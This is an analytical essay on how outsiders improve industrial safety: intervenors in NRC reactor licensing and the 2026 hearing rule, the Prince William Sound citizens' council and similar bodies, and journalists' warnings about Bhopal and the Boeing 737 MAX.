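Critics of intervention think that the delay and expense far outweighed any such gains. The law firm Orrick argues in *NRC Proposes to Streamline Contested Hearings in Licensing Proceedings* (2026) that hearings are slow, formal and expensive and have at times dragged on over issues with little effect on safety. The economists James Quirk and Katsuaki Terasawa wrote in 1981 that reactors that entered licensing in 1965 took an average of five years and nine months to begin commercial operation. The average was seven years and one month for reactors that entered in 1968, and they expected more than 12 years for applications from 1970. They concluded that intervenors, on average, lengthened the process and raised utilities' costs.

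But much else changed in those years. Reactors became much bigger, the AEC kept adding requirements, and Calvert Cliffs forced new environmental reviews. Hansell also quotes a 1981 House committee report that blamed construction problems, difficulty raising money and "plain old mistakes by utility management". Comparing contested plants with uncontested ones can't settle the question either, because opponents probably choose the plants with the worst sites or the weakest management, and those plants would be slow anyway.

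The delay that a hearing causes also depends heavily on when it starts. Suppose the staff need 18 months to review an application and a contested hearing takes 12. If the hearing starts after the review, it adds a year and the license comes at month 30. If it starts at month 5, it ends at month 17, before the staff finish, and adds no delay. Until 2026 the NRC generally held the evidentiary hearing after the relevant staff review. Burdick and colleagues estimate that the hearing could then take a year or more to reach a decision.

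The Turkey Point case in Florida shows how hard it is to assign blame for licensing delays. A board ruled on a contention about injecting wastewater underground in July 2017, about nine months after the staff finished the environmental review. The license did not follow until April 2018 because consultations and a hurricane delayed the mandatory hearing, so the intervenors did not cause the final delay. The 13 mandatory hearings added between four and seven months each, 5.6 on average, and no member of the public was a party to any of them.

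Delay can be very expensive when it does happen. Each Diablo Canyon reactor earned $2.4 million a day around 1990. At that rate, a six-month delay in starting a finished reactor would postpone nearly $440 million in revenue while interest on the construction loans kept adding up. The NRC estimated that its proposal to streamline contested hearings would save the public, industry and government a total of $51.7 million over five years, or about three weeks' revenue from one of those reactors.

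Some opponents wanted the delay. Hansell warns groups that a lawsuit alone is unlikely to stop a plant, but he also describes the Bailly plant in Indiana. It won its construction permit over intervenors' objections, and the utility later canceled it as demand fell and costs rose. An intervenor who can hold up a license has bargaining power, much as the resident inspectors at Diablo Canyon did when they could hold up a restart. A company may agree to an extra inspection because it wants the hearing over. But the intervenor has the same leverage when the safety objection is weak.

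### Narrower rights in 1989 and 2004

In 1982 a Department of Energy task force said that hearings were delayed because boards admitted vague contentions and were reluctant to limit cross-examination, and because the NRC's staff met intervenors to help them write their contentions. Hansell thought the report misguided, but the NRC went on to deal with the first two complaints.

In 1989 the NRC tightened its requirements for contentions to deal with vague ones. Until then, a petitioner had to state the basis of a contention with reasonable specificity and could look for evidence later, partly by questioning the other side. The new rule required enough supporting facts or expert opinion at the outset to show a genuine dispute on a point that mattered. The Union of Concerned Scientists sued and lost. The rule kept out unsupported objections, but also suspicions that only the company's own records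 could confirm. The same year, the NRC began allowing a single combined license to build and operate a reactor. Opponents of a plant licensed this way have their main hearing before construction and only a limited one before it starts up.

The NRC's *Changes to Adjudicatory Process* (2004) presents its new hearing rules as a way to make hearings more efficient and focus everyone's limited resources. In most reactor cases, intervenors lost the automatic right to cross-examine witnesses. They also lost depositions, in which lawyers question witnesses under oath before the hearing, and had to rely on the exchange of documents. They had to file their contentions with the petition, whereas the old rules had let them add contentions afterward.

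A technically trained board may well ask better questions than a volunteer would. But if Hansell was right that fear of cross-examination made the staff more careful, the NRC weakened one of the main benefits of intervention by restricting such questioning. Ford and Kendall's long questioning of witnesses in 1972 would need special permission in an ordinary reactor case today.

### Who pays for the experts?

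The applicant pays for its own experts and, through fees, for most of the NRC's review. Intervenors other than states have to raise their own money, usually from members, donors or foundations. The NRC decided in 1976 not to fund intervenors, and Congress later forbade it to, at first through yearly spending bills and since 1992 through a permanent ban. A separate federal law makes the government pay the legal costs of some parties who win against it in a hearing, but it doesn't cover hearings on whether to grant or renew a license.

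California does it differently for cases before its Public Utilities Commission, which sets electricity rates. Since the 1980s a customer group can claim its reasonable costs, including lawyers and expert witnesses, if it made a substantial contribution to the commission's decision and could not have taken part without serious financial hardship. The utility pays and recovers the money from all its customers. Because the group is paid only after the case ends, and only if it contributed, it has little reason to drag out a weak case, but it needs enough money to last until then.

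The state scheme does not cover the hearings where reactor safety is the main subject, because only the federal government regulates radiation hazards at nuclear plants. A Californian group can therefore be paid to argue that Diablo Canyon costs too much, but has to raise its own money to argue before the NRC that the plant is dangerous. Rate cases can still involve safety, and a settlement in one created the plant's independent safety committee.

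Lack of money also affects who speaks for a group. A member who isn't a lawyer can represent it before the NRC, which saves a lot in legal fees. In its March 2026 proposal, the NRC (2026) sought to end this practice on the grounds that such representatives often misunderstood the rules and wasted participants' time. It also wanted petitioners to argue the merits of a contention before the board decided whether to admit it, so a group would have had to pay for much of its expert work without knowing whether it would be admitted.

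### Deadlines since 2024

The final rule included neither of those ideas, but the pressure for speed behind them continued. In 2024 Congress passed the ADVANCE Act, which sets deadlines for certain reactors that reuse an approved design at or next to an existing nuclear site. The NRC has two years from accepting an application to finish any hearings, and 25 months to decide. In May 2025 President Trump went further, ordering the NRC in Executive Order 14300 to decide on any new reactor within 18 months and on the continued operation of an existing one within a year, and to streamline its public hearings.

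The NRC changed the mandatory hearings first. Its *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026) took effect in April. In a June policy statement, the NRC (2026) argued that the hearing requirement should be reexamined because it was nearly 70 years old and dated from when commercial reactors were new and unproven. Nuclear News' *NRC making changes to mandatory hearings timeline* (2026) reported that the June changes would apply immediately to reactor applications already under review, but not to contested hearings.

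The rule on contested hearings came out on November 3, 2026, and applies to cases the NRC announces on or after December 3. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) calls it the most significant change to the NRC's hearing procedures since 2004.

| | 2004 rules | 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the evidentiary hearing | Generally after the relevant staff review | As soon as practicable after the board admits a contention |
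| Expected length | Often years for the whole proceeding | About 11 to 13.5 months for most cases, under six for the simplest |
| Documents | Staff file plus monthly disclosures | No staff file; parties may leave out nonpublic drafts and certain internal communications |
| Contention | Facts or expert opinion showing a genuine dispute | The same, and the petitioner must name the legal requirement and state whether the application omits something or gets it wrong |
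| Non-lawyers representing groups | Allowed | Allowed |

The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said in an announcement that the rule "preserves public participation while making the hearing process more efficient" (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases*, 2026). His claim has some merit. The test for standing is the same, and starting hearings earlier removes most of the delay that critics complained about. It could also help intervenors, because a company can change a design more cheaply before the staff have approved it.

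It also means that intervenors will often argue their case before the staff finish the safety review, which is where an outsider would look for weak points in the application. Intervenors can raise new contentions later if they have materially new information, but after a set date a new contention has to meet the much stricter test for reopening a closed case. The Diablo Canyon design error would have faced that test under either set of rules, since it surfaced after the hearings on earthquakes had ended.

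The change to disclosure may matter more. The strongest evidence in the cooling hearings was that the government's own experts disagreed with its official position, and an intervenor is unlikely to learn of such disagreement from the documents an agency chooses to publish. Still, the loss may be small, because parties already commonly left out drafts and internal messages, and much of what the staff file contained is now online.

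## Do local communities with a formal role make hazardous sites safer?

An intervenor's rights end with the licensing case, but neighbors may live beside the site for decades, so some governments have given them a lasting role. The best-documented example is a citizens' council in Alaska that has watched oil tankers since 1989. It can't give orders, but tanker companies changed their practices after it pressed them. It is much harder to establish whether such bodies prevent accidents.

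### Four arrangements

On March 24, 1989, the tanker Exxon Valdez hit a reef in Prince William Sound and spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil. Congress responded with the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. In it, Congress noted that many people blamed the spill on complacency in industry and government. It called local involvement one way to combat that complacency. The Prince William Sound Regional Citizens' Advisory Council has 19 member organizations, including cities, Alaska Native corporations, and fishing and environmental groups. Alyeska, the oil company consortium that runs the Trans-Alaska pipeline and its terminal at Valdez, funds the council under a 1990 contract.

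A 1988 rate settlement created the Diablo Canyon Independent Safety Committee. The governor, the attorney general and the head of the state energy commission each appoint one of its three members, all nuclear specialists. The members hold public meetings near the plant, but they do not represent its neighbors. The committee began work in 1990, as the Berkeley researchers were finishing their fieldwork, so it did not produce the good habits they saw at the plant.

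France has a local information commission at nearly every major nuclear site. The first began in the 1970s, and a 2006 law gave them all a firm legal basis. Local elected officials hold at least half the seats, alongside environmental groups, trade unions and experts.

The US Toxics Release Inventory gives neighbors only information. Congress created it in 1986, after the Bhopal disaster and a smaller leak at a chemical plant in West Virginia. Industrial plants above a certain size must report each year how much of each listed chemical they release, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures.

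| | Legal basis | Who pays | Access | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska council | Federal law and a contract | Alyeska | Terminal visits, company reports, spill drills | Advice only; cannot sue except over contracts |
| Diablo Canyon committee | State-approved settlement | The utility's customers | Plant visits and documents | Recommendations, which the utility answers |
| French commissions | National law | State and local government | Documents and incident reports from the operator | Opinions; can commission studies |
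| Toxics Release Inventory | Federal law | Plants report; EPA publishes | Annual estimates of releases | None |

### How Prince William Sound got its tractor tugs

When the first loaded tanker left Valdez in 1977, an ordinary tug followed at a distance and turned back after the narrows near the port. Fishermen and other residents later asked for better escorts, but they could do little except answer occasional calls for public comment, and nobody took their advice. PWSRCAC's *Chronology of Prevention and Response Tugs in Prince William Sound* (2006) traces the later history of the tugs.

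Two weeks after the spill, before the council existed, the state ordered two tugs to accompany every outbound tanker to Hinchinbrook Entrance, where the Sound meets the open ocean. The council's contribution was to press for tractor tugs, which are powerful and can push or pull in any direction. In April 1990 its representatives visited Sullom Voe, an oil terminal in Shetland, and saw loaded tankers leave tethered to tugs of this kind. In September 1992 the council asked the Coast Guard to require two tractor tugs as escorts for all but small tankers. The Coast Guard's 1994 rule covered only single-hulled tankers and did not require tractor tugs.

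The council had more success with the state. The council, the tanker owners and the Coast Guard had commissioned a study of whether the existing tugs could control a disabled tanker. The study, finished in July 1994, found several weaknesses, particularly in bad weather. Alaskan law required tanker companies to use the "best available technology", and in August 1995 the state's environmental agency decided it could not say the escorts met this standard. It still approved the companies' spill plans that October, on condition that they improve the escorts. A fishermen's association on the council and two council board members challenged the approval.

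Early in 1997 the governor and the agency insisted, in closed meetings, that the companies build tractor tugs able to help the largest tankers in bad weather. The companies agreed in March, although they reported that their analysis of one existing class of tug had found no additional capability. When the state granted the fishermen a hearing in June, the companies threatened to delay the tug project until the hearing was over. Council members and the fishermen persuaded the companies to continue. The first new tug joined the fleet in May 1999, nearly seven years after the council had asked for one.

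The companies also resisted comparing the tug stationed at Hinchinbrook Entrance with the new ones. They argued in 1998 that the law let the state consider only existing technology, and the new tugs were still being built. In December 1999 three companies appealed against the state's conditions, which they said created an improper level of uncertainty. The council gave notice that it would intervene on the state's side. Alyeska warned that this would violate both the 1990 act and the contract, and the council stayed out, but two of its member governments asked to intervene in their own names. The companies withdrew the appeal in March 2000 after talks with the state, and in 2001 the state approved one of the newer tugs for the entrance.

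The council wrote this history, and it has an interest in looking useful. But its 1992 comments were on record years before the governor demanded tractor tugs, and it helped pay for the study that found weaknesses in the old tugs. The companies acted because of a threat from the state. They could also pass on part of the cost, because the pipeline tariff covers the escorts and oil producers deduct the tariff before they calculate what they owe the state.

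It is uncertain whether the tugs prevented a spill. *The Prince William Sound Risk Assessment* describes how the oil companies, government and citizens disagreed about which safety measures worked, and hired consultants to build a shared model. That 1996 study judged the escorts the most effective measure so far. Two years later the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, concluded that the study relied too much on expert judgment and too little on data. No tanker has had a comparable spill in the Sound since 1989, but double hulls have become standard, and far fewer tankers sail because Alaska's North Slope now produces about a quarter of the oil it did at its peak. The escorts also bring some danger. In December 2009 a tug that had been checking the route for ice ran onto Bligh Reef, the reef the Exxon Valdez hit.

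### Does publishing the data work by itself?

Manufacturers' reported releases of the chemicals originally on the Toxics Release Inventory fell by nearly half between 1988 and 1999. It is unclear whether publicity caused this drop, though the program's supporters often cite it as proof that publicity works. Every plant above the threshold had to start reporting at once, so there was no comparable group that did not report, and nobody had matching figures from before the program.

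James Hamilton found that when the EPA published the first data on companies' toxic releases in June 1989, the listed companies in it lost an average of $4.1 million in market value that day. In 1997 Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen found that the 40 companies whose share prices had fallen most later cut their emissions by more than others in their industries. This is probably the best evidence that publication itself changed what companies released. It isn't conclusive, because a company with an unusually bad first year would probably have improved somewhat anyway.

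Drinking water offers a cleaner test. In the late 1990s, American water suppliers had to start writing annual reports on contaminants, but only those serving more than 10,000 people had to mail them to customers. Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead compared larger and smaller suppliers among 517 in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003 and estimated that mailing the reports cut violations by 30% to 44%. The reports covered customers' own tap water, which is more personal than a national list of chemicals.

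Some of the inventory's decline reflects changes in reporting rather than lower releases. A plant does not have to report a chemical if it uses less than a set amount, which for many uses is 10,000 pounds a year. Suppose a plant uses 10,500 pounds of a solvent and releases 4,000. If it cuts its use to 9,900 pounds and releases the same share, actual releases fall by about 230 pounds, but the public figure falls by 4,000 because the plant stops reporting. Bennear estimated in 2008 that reporting thresholds might account for as much as 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts. Plants also estimate most of their releases instead of measuring them, so a new estimation method can lower the reported figure even if releases stay the same. Scott de Marchi and Hamilton compared the reports with the EPA's air monitors in 2006 and found that the monitors did not always show the declines that companies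 had reported.

Publication probably reduced emissions, but by less than the totals suggest. The inventory is also a poor guide to accidents. Neighbors can use it to learn how much chlorine a plant released last year, but not whether a relief valve is stuck. Someone who can visit the plant and ask questions is more likely to find that out.

### Taking the operator's money

The obvious objection to the Alaska council is that it might hesitate to embarrass Alyeska, which funds it. In PWSRCAC's *2025 Recertification Evaluation* (2025), the council reports receiving about $4.27 million in its 2025 fiscal year.

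The council's record suggests otherwise. Current and former Alyeska employees brought the council safety concerns, some about tank vents that snow and ice had broken in 2022. The council hired the lawyer Billie Garde to investigate, and her 2023 report documented unacceptable safety risks at the terminal. Alyeska then reviewed its own practices, hired an outside auditor and began to improve its training and its assessment of risky work. In 2025 the council published an estimate of how much vapor had escaped through the broken vents. Alyeska disputes the estimate.

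The terms of the funding help to explain this independence. The contract lasts as long as oil flows through the pipeline, and PWSRCAC's *Contract between the Council and Alyeska* quotes a clause denying the company "any degree of control" over the council. Alyeska also cannot easily end the contract, because a fallback provision in the 1990 act would then keep the companies' spill plans valid only while they fund a citizens' council.

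The money does come with constraints. The 1999 warning kept the council out of an important case. During the risk study, oil companies shared private data on condition that the council's four representatives keep some of it from the public and the rest of the council. Devens, the council's executive director at the time, acknowledges in *Community Involvement Versus Big Oil* (2000) that some members of the public criticized the council for this. The funding has also not grown much from its initial $2 million in 1990, while consumer prices have more than doubled.

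The main outside evaluation, *Oil Spill Prevention* by Congress's audit office (GAO), dates from 1993. It covered this council and a sister council in Alaska's Cook Inlet. The auditors found that both handled their money properly and had brought about many positive changes. They also found considerable mistrust between the councils and the industry, which does not suggest that the industry had captured the councils.

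Public money avoids the problem of operator funding but tends to be scarce. In the 2010s France's nuclear safety authority gave all the local commissions and their national federation about one million euros a year between them, far less than the Alaskan council alone received. Under the 2006 law, the commissions were meant to receive part of the tax on nuclear installations, but the government has not given them a share.

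### Can ordinary residents judge technical work?

Council members mostly hire experts to assess technical questions. Each of the terminal's 14 crude oil tanks sits above a buried asphalt liner meant to catch spills. Investigations between 2014 and 2017 found cracks and holes in the liners. The council raised the problem with the state in 2019 and commissioned engineers, who showed in 2023 that an electrical survey could locate holes without digging and that Alyeska would need to test at least 20% of the area. The state has told Alyeska to start inspections by July 2026 and finish by November 2028. In August 2025, however, Alyeska replaced the electrical method with a plan to flood the liners. The council's advice did not make the work fast, but the problem might have received much less attention without the council.

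France's oldest commission, at the Fessenheim plant on the German border, did something similar by having independent scientists examine the reactors' ten-yearly safety reviews. Diablo Canyon's committee avoids the problem by appointing only specialists, but as a result no member has the job of speaking for the people nearby.

### Quiet years and local jobs

Devens was mayor of Valdez when the Exxon Valdez ran aground, and he says one cause of the spill was that most Alaskans weren't paying attention. He also says the council now remembers some oil issues better than the industry does, partly because board members can serve any number of terms.

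The council has outlasted the initial anger, and its volunteers seem to have stayed alert longer than the government. Each morning its staff read Alyeska's reports on tanker schedules and on which tugs and barges are available. It agreed in 1998 to a smaller tug fleet because better tugs were coming, and opposed a further cut in 2000. In 2025, after Alaska's senators took up concerns in the Garde report, federal auditors reported on the state and federal office that oversees the pipeline. The council had been complaining for over 15 years that this oversight was shrinking.

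The worry that communities depend on the site economically is harder to answer. Valdez relies heavily on the terminal, but the city is only one of the council's 19 members, and several other seats belong to fishing towns that would lose their income in a spill. In France, many of the officials on a commission represent towns that depend on the plant for taxes and jobs. Membership rules can therefore limit the problem but not remove it. About 350 vessels, many of them local fishing boats, have contracts with Alyeska to help clean up a spill. When the Coast Guard moved in 2023 to require inspection certificates for boats that tow spill equipment, the council joined Alyeska in seeking a way to spare them. PWSRCAC's *Council recertification application for public review* reports that Congress provided one in December 2025. The council argued that the inspections would force many boats out and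 weaken the response to a spill. That may well be right, but the council was also arguing for less inspection of boats that earn money for some of its constituents.

### What the useful bodies share

The Alaskan and French bodies have been most useful when they had steady funding to hire their own experts and could get information the company hadn't chosen to publish. It also helps if the members would suffer from an accident themselves. Even good access has limits. The Alaskan council asked Alyeska and the state fire marshal for the investigation report on an August 2023 fire near one of the terminal's oil tanks, and still had not received it more than two years later.

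Most importantly, someone with legal power has to want the advice. The tractor tugs arrived because the state was willing to withhold its full approval. In December 2003 the companies proposed replacing a highly capable tug with a cheaper one. The council objected in writing on December 24 that the existing tug was much better for spill response, but the state accepted the change as routine on January 2.

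## What do journalists find that insiders and regulators miss?

Journalists seldom discover a hazard that nobody inside the organization knew about. More often they learn of a problem an employee has already seen, check it and publish it. This is still useful, because each employee may know only part of the problem and the regulator may know none of it. But reporters cannot force anyone to act. Two years before the 1984 Bhopal disaster, a local journalist warned that the city's chemical plant was dangerous, and nothing changed. There is better evidence that press coverage deters other companies, because managers who see a neighboring company's violations in the news become more careful.

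### From a worried employee to the front page

Reporters lack the access that the Alaskan council had, so their safety investigations usually start with a worried employee or former employee. The best sources are those who can also provide a document, because a company can dismiss an unnamed employee as someone with a grudge more easily than it can dismiss its own inspection report.

Most reporters can't tell a serious flaw in an engineering analysis from a trivial one, so they look for an independent expert who can, preferably one willing to speak under their own name. Before publishing, they send their findings to the company and the regulator for comment. This catches mistakes and reduces the risk of a lawsuit. It also warns the company, which can then act before the problem becomes public.

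After publication, a regulator may open an inquiry, legislators may hold a hearing, or bigger newspapers may take up the story, but sometimes nobody does anything.

### Bhopal, 1982

In 1980 the Indian government allowed Union Carbide, an American chemical company, to make methyl isocyanate at its pesticide plant in Bhopal. The plant had previously imported this highly poisonous liquid. In December 1981 phosgene, another poison used in the process, drenched a worker named Mohammed Ashraf while he was cleaning a pipe. He died the next day.

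Rajkumar Keswani, a freelance journalist who lived near the plant, already knew from a friend who worked there that it had safety problems. According to Hazarika's *Bhopal* (1988), Ashraf's death turned Keswani's curiosity into an investigation. It took him nine months, and two former employees whom the plant had fired helped him, according to Bhopal Medical Appeal's *Rajkumar Keswani, Journalist Who Predicted Bhopal, Dies of Covid*.

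Keswani published his first article in September 1982 in *Rapat*, a small Hindi weekly that he owned. The headline was a plea to readers to save the city. He published two more in early October. On October 5, between those two articles, gas leaked from the plant, and thousands of people fled the neighboring slums for several hours. Senior Union Carbide executives were in town at the time for a "Safety Week". In November Keswani wrote to Arjun Singh, the state's chief minister, and got no reply.

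The state government insisted that the plant was safe. *Grim Warning from Bhopal*, a Mainstream Weekly article from the week after the disaster, quotes the state labor minister telling the legislature in 1982, "There is no danger to Bhopal nor will there be." The chief minister assured legislators that he had inspected the plant himself, according to the Indian broadcaster NDTV.

People inside the plant were worried too. The article *Bhopal Lives* reports that in May 1982 a team from Union Carbide's American headquarters found 61 safety and maintenance problems there, 30 of them major. After Ashraf's death, the plant's medical officer, Kumkum Saxena, pressed for a plan to evacuate the neighborhood. She says in the International Campaign for Justice in Bhopal's *Why I quit Carbide before 1984, by their medical officer Kumkum Saxena* that managers brushed her off, and she left.

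*Rapat* made no money and Keswani closed it. He later wrote for *Jansatta*, a Hindi daily owned by the country's largest newspaper group, and repeated his warning there in June 1984. By then he had the American team's report. Jaising (2021), in *Rajkumar Keswani’s warning about a gas tragedy in Bhopal*, says Keswani quoted it extensively and predicted that a serious leak would leave no witness to describe it.

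On the night of December 2, about 40 tons of methyl isocyanate escaped. The gas killed more than 1,600 people in the first few days, and later estimates of the death toll range from about 4,000 to 10,000 or more. Keswani won a journalism prize the next year. In his acceptance speech he said that he might be the first person to receive it for a failure, and that nobody would have noticed his work if it had succeeded.

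### The Boeing 737 MAX, 2019

On October 29, 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. Suspicion soon fell on new flight software called MCAS, which could push the plane's nose down without any command from the pilots. A faulty sensor had triggered it repeatedly, and the crew could not keep the nose up.

Dominic Gates, a reporter at the *Seattle Times*, investigated how the Federal Aviation Administration approved MCAS. His sources were current and former engineers who had worked on the approval or knew the paperwork, and all asked for anonymity. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Dominic Gates, Steve Miletich, Mike Baker and Lewis Kamb* (2020) reprints his article of March 17, 2019, and the stories that followed.

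The engineers told Gates that FAA managers had pressed them to hand more and more of the safety work to Boeing, which was trying to catch up with a rival Airbus jet. Boeing employees authorized to act for the FAA wrote the safety analysis of MCAS, which stated that the software could move the plane's horizontal tail by at most 0.6 degrees. After flight tests Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, but the old figure remained in at least some parts of the analysis. FAA engineers learned the new one only from a bulletin that Boeing sent to airlines after the crash.

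The analysis also ignored that MCAS could reset and activate again each time a pilot countered it. The tail could travel a little under 5 degrees in total, so two uncorrected activations of 2.5 degrees were enough to move it to its nose-down limit. At 0.6 degrees, it would have taken about eight.

The design of MCAS did not fit even Boeing's own safety rating. Boeing had rated an MCAS failure during an extreme maneuver as "hazardous", which requires the probability of failure to be below one in 10 million. Designers normally need two separate sensors to meet that requirement, and MCAS relied on one. Peter Lemme, a former Boeing flight controls engineer, told Gates on the record that he did not think this was acceptable.

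Gates seems to have found something that many insiders had missed. FAA engineers knew the 0.6 figure, Boeing knew the 2.5 figure, and the crash investigators knew that MCAS had fired more than 20 times in one flight. Gates put these facts side by side. He was also lucky that Boeing had already published the new limit in its bulletin and that investigators had released flight recorder data.

On March 6 the *Seattle Times* sent Boeing and the FAA the details of its article and asked for comment. On March 10 another 737 MAX crashed, in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the plane on March 13, after most of the world had done so. The article came out four days later, too late to cause the grounding, but it gave one of the first detailed accounts of how the FAA had approved the plane. Boeing said the article contained "significant mischaracterizations" without saying what they were,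 but on March 11 it had already outlined a software fix that dealt with the engineers' main complaints. Under the fix, MCAS would use both sensors, activate only once per event, and have a limit on how far it could move the tail.

In May, Gates and his colleague Mike Baker reported on a Boeing engineer who was supposed to represent the FAA inside the company. In 2016 he had insisted on stricter tests of the system that puts out engine fires, and his fellow certification engineers agreed. Boeing removed him from the program less than a month later. Congress later investigated how the FAA had approved the 737 MAX, and the paper's reporting won a Pulitzer Prize.

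### Why did officials ignore one warning and not the other?

Two cases can't show which difference mattered most, but they can make some explanations less likely. Keswani's evidence was not obviously weaker, since by 1984 he had inside sources and a damning report by the company's own inspectors.

Keswani had a much weaker platform than the *Seattle Times*. *Twenty Years On*, a paper for a 2004 conference in Bhopal, points out that the only explicit warning on record appeared in the Hindi press, while policymakers paid attention to the English-language papers. The *Seattle Times* is the leading newspaper in the region where Boeing builds its airliners, and national outlets such as Fortune (2019) and Time repeated its findings almost at once. But readership can't be the whole explanation, because Keswani's last warning appeared in a paper owned by India's biggest newspaper group and also achieved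 nothing.

The death toll probably mattered more. When Gates's article came out, 346 people had died in two crashes and the plane was grounded worldwide, whereas one worker had died when Keswani wrote in 1982. The October leak may even have made the plant look safer, since the staff plugged it quickly and the people who had fled came home. Boeing and the FAA had Gates's findings four days before the Ethiopian crash, and the planes kept flying. That was little time to act, but the *Seattle Times*, like Keswani, did not prevent a disaster. Its reporting had more effect than his partly because it was published after the crashes.

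Another difference is that more people could respond to warnings about Boeing than to warnings about the Bhopal plant. In Bhopal a warning had to persuade the state government, which had reasons to ignore it. With an election coming, the government had given people in the shantytowns around the plant deeds to their land. *Mainstream Weekly* reported that Union Carbide's guest house had entertained many ministers and that the company employed a local politician from the ruling party as its legal adviser. A city official who asked the company in 1975 to move the plant was soon transferred. Boeing faced foreign regulators who could ground its planes without American permission, as well as Congress, criminal investigators and the lawyers of victims' families, so a warning that one of them ignored could still reach the others.

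Reporting on Bhopal did eventually change the law in the United States. The *New York Times* published more than 50 articles about the disaster between December 4 and December 18, 1984. Within days of the disaster, Congress held a hearing near a similar Union Carbide plant in West Virginia, and two years later it created the public inventory of toxic releases. Hazarika covered the disaster for the *Times* and later wrote *From Bhopal to Superfund* for Harvard's Shorenstein Center. He writes there that the story would have had no impact in the United States if the company had not been American.

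### How much does publicity deter?

Reporters can make a hazardous industry safer by detecting a particular problem, such as missing safety equipment at one factory. They can also deter problems, because managers who fear exposure avoid them. Keswani's reporting detected a hazard but did not deter anyone. Deterrence is harder to see because the violations it prevents never happen, so the evidence for it comes from statistics.

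The strongest study is about government press releases. In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency, told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to a fine above a cutoff, $40,000 in most regions and $45,000 in the rest. The offices sent the releases to local newspapers and trade publications. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) compares how nearby sites changed after fines just above and just below the cutoff. Where the cutoff was $40,000, a site fined $41,000 was probably much like one fined $39,000, but it was far more likely to get a press release. If nearby sites improved more after the higher fines, the publicity was probably the reason. OSHA did not announce the cutoff, so employers had no reason to bargain a fine down to just below it.

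In Johnson's 2017 draft, a press release led other sites in the same sector within five kilometers to commit 1.7 fewer violations on average, a drop of 73%. These sites also had fewer of the serious accidents that trigger an inspection. An earlier study found that an inspection reduces later violations at the inspected site itself by 28% to 48%. In the published version, Johnson estimates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to match the effect of one press release on compliance. His draft put the figure at 40 or more, so the exact number is uncertain, but either would make press releases an efficient tool for an agency that can inspect few workplaces. In 2016 OSHA and its state counterparts made 75,000 inspections for 8 million workplaces, a rate at which inspecting each workplace once would take more than a century.

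Nearby employers seem to have improved because they feared how their workers would react. The draft found large improvements in areas with strong unions and none where unions were weak. Johnson's 2022 slides report that the effect was also larger in places with robust local newspapers. In the earlier example of a manager deciding whether to hide an error, the only penalty for discovery came from the regulator. Workers who can strike, quit or demand higher pay can also penalize an employer, so the news can have an effect if workers act on it, even when officials don't.

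Johnson's study has limits as evidence about journalism. OSHA's inspectors had already found the violations, and newspapers only publicized them. The study covers the 29 states where OSHA enforces the rules directly. The violations are also mostly ordinary. One typical press release, which the local paper in Gainesville, Georgia, covered the same day, described a poultry plant that lacked standard guardrails and used flexible cords in place of fixed wiring. A manager can fix such problems faster than the decay of a chemical plant.

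Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter (2022), in *When the local newspaper leaves town*, studied local facilities of publicly listed companies using a database of penalties compiled by Good Jobs First, a group that tracks corporate misconduct. After a community's newspaper closed, violations at these facilities rose by 1.1% and penalties by 15.2%. They concluded that neither a weak local economy nor troubles at the companies explained the increases.

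The small recorded rise in violations may understate the real one, because the database contains only violations that a government agency caught. If newspapers also help agencies catch violations, a closure should reduce the share that gets recorded even as behavior gets worse. Suppose companies in a town commit 100 violations a year and agencies catch half of them. The newspaper closes, violations rise to 110, and agencies now catch only 46%. The database would then contain about 51 violations, roughly 1% more than before, although companies are breaking the rules 10% more often.

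The rise in penalties suggests the violations became more serious. In an article excerpted by Talking Biz News, Heese says a company can pay a regulator's penalty without harm to its reputation if the local press doesn't report it. The database combines safety violations with other wrongdoing, such as financial fraud, so the study is weaker evidence about accidents than about rule-breaking in general.

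Other research also suggests that newspaper closures affect what happens after a wrongdoer is caught. Researchers writing in the Columbia Journalism Review found that prosecutors in corruption cases were more likely to offer plea deals, and less likely to go to trial, after a newspaper had closed. They also looked for signs that newspapers' own investigations led to cases, by counting public records requests and articles that mentioned officials. Neither count was meaningfully related to the rate of corruption cases.

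### How often does the press find the problem first?

The best-known count of who detects wrongdoing covers financial fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales traced who first exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, industry regulators and the media 13% each, auditors 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the main regulator of financial markets, 7%.

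The press therefore did better than the official checkers, though it still found only about one case in eight. Some of those cases may well have begun with a tip from an employee. The three economists could also count only frauds that came out, and in 2023 they estimated that only about a third do in normal times. They based this estimate on former clients of Arthur Andersen, companies that faced unusually close scrutiny after the accounting firm collapsed in 2002. If the press finds 13% of that third, it finds about 4% of all frauds. This figure is rough because it combines two different samples.

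The share may be lower still for safety hazards. A financial fraud leaves records that outsiders can check against a company's public accounts, and some investors make money by exposing it. Outsiders have no similar way to make money by noticing a corroded valve in a chemical plant. But employees have a stronger motive to speak up about a hazard that could kill them than about fraud.

### What reporters overlook

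Most reporters arrive after the accident. The *New York Times* had four people in Bhopal at one point in December 1984, while Keswani had worked on the story largely alone. Reporting after an accident can still uncover its cause quickly. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight over Oregon. An anonymous commenter on an aviation website, who seemed to know Boeing's factory records well, wrote that Boeing workers had failed to refit the bolts that held the panel. The *Seattle Times* reported this about two weeks before federal investigators published evidence that the bolts had been missing. The report helped explain the accident, but a reporter who had heard about the missing bolts before the accident could have done far more good.

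Editors also give some accidents more attention than others. *Twenty Years On* compares two Indian fires. After a 2004 school fire that killed more than 90 children, the press covered the horror for a few days and made little effort to connect it with earlier disasters. But after a 1997 cinema fire in a fairly affluent part of Delhi, the press kept following the questions of compensation and criminal liability. Hazards that build up slowly are harder to get into the news. The FAA had been handing safety work to Boeing for years, and the practice became international news only after two crashes.

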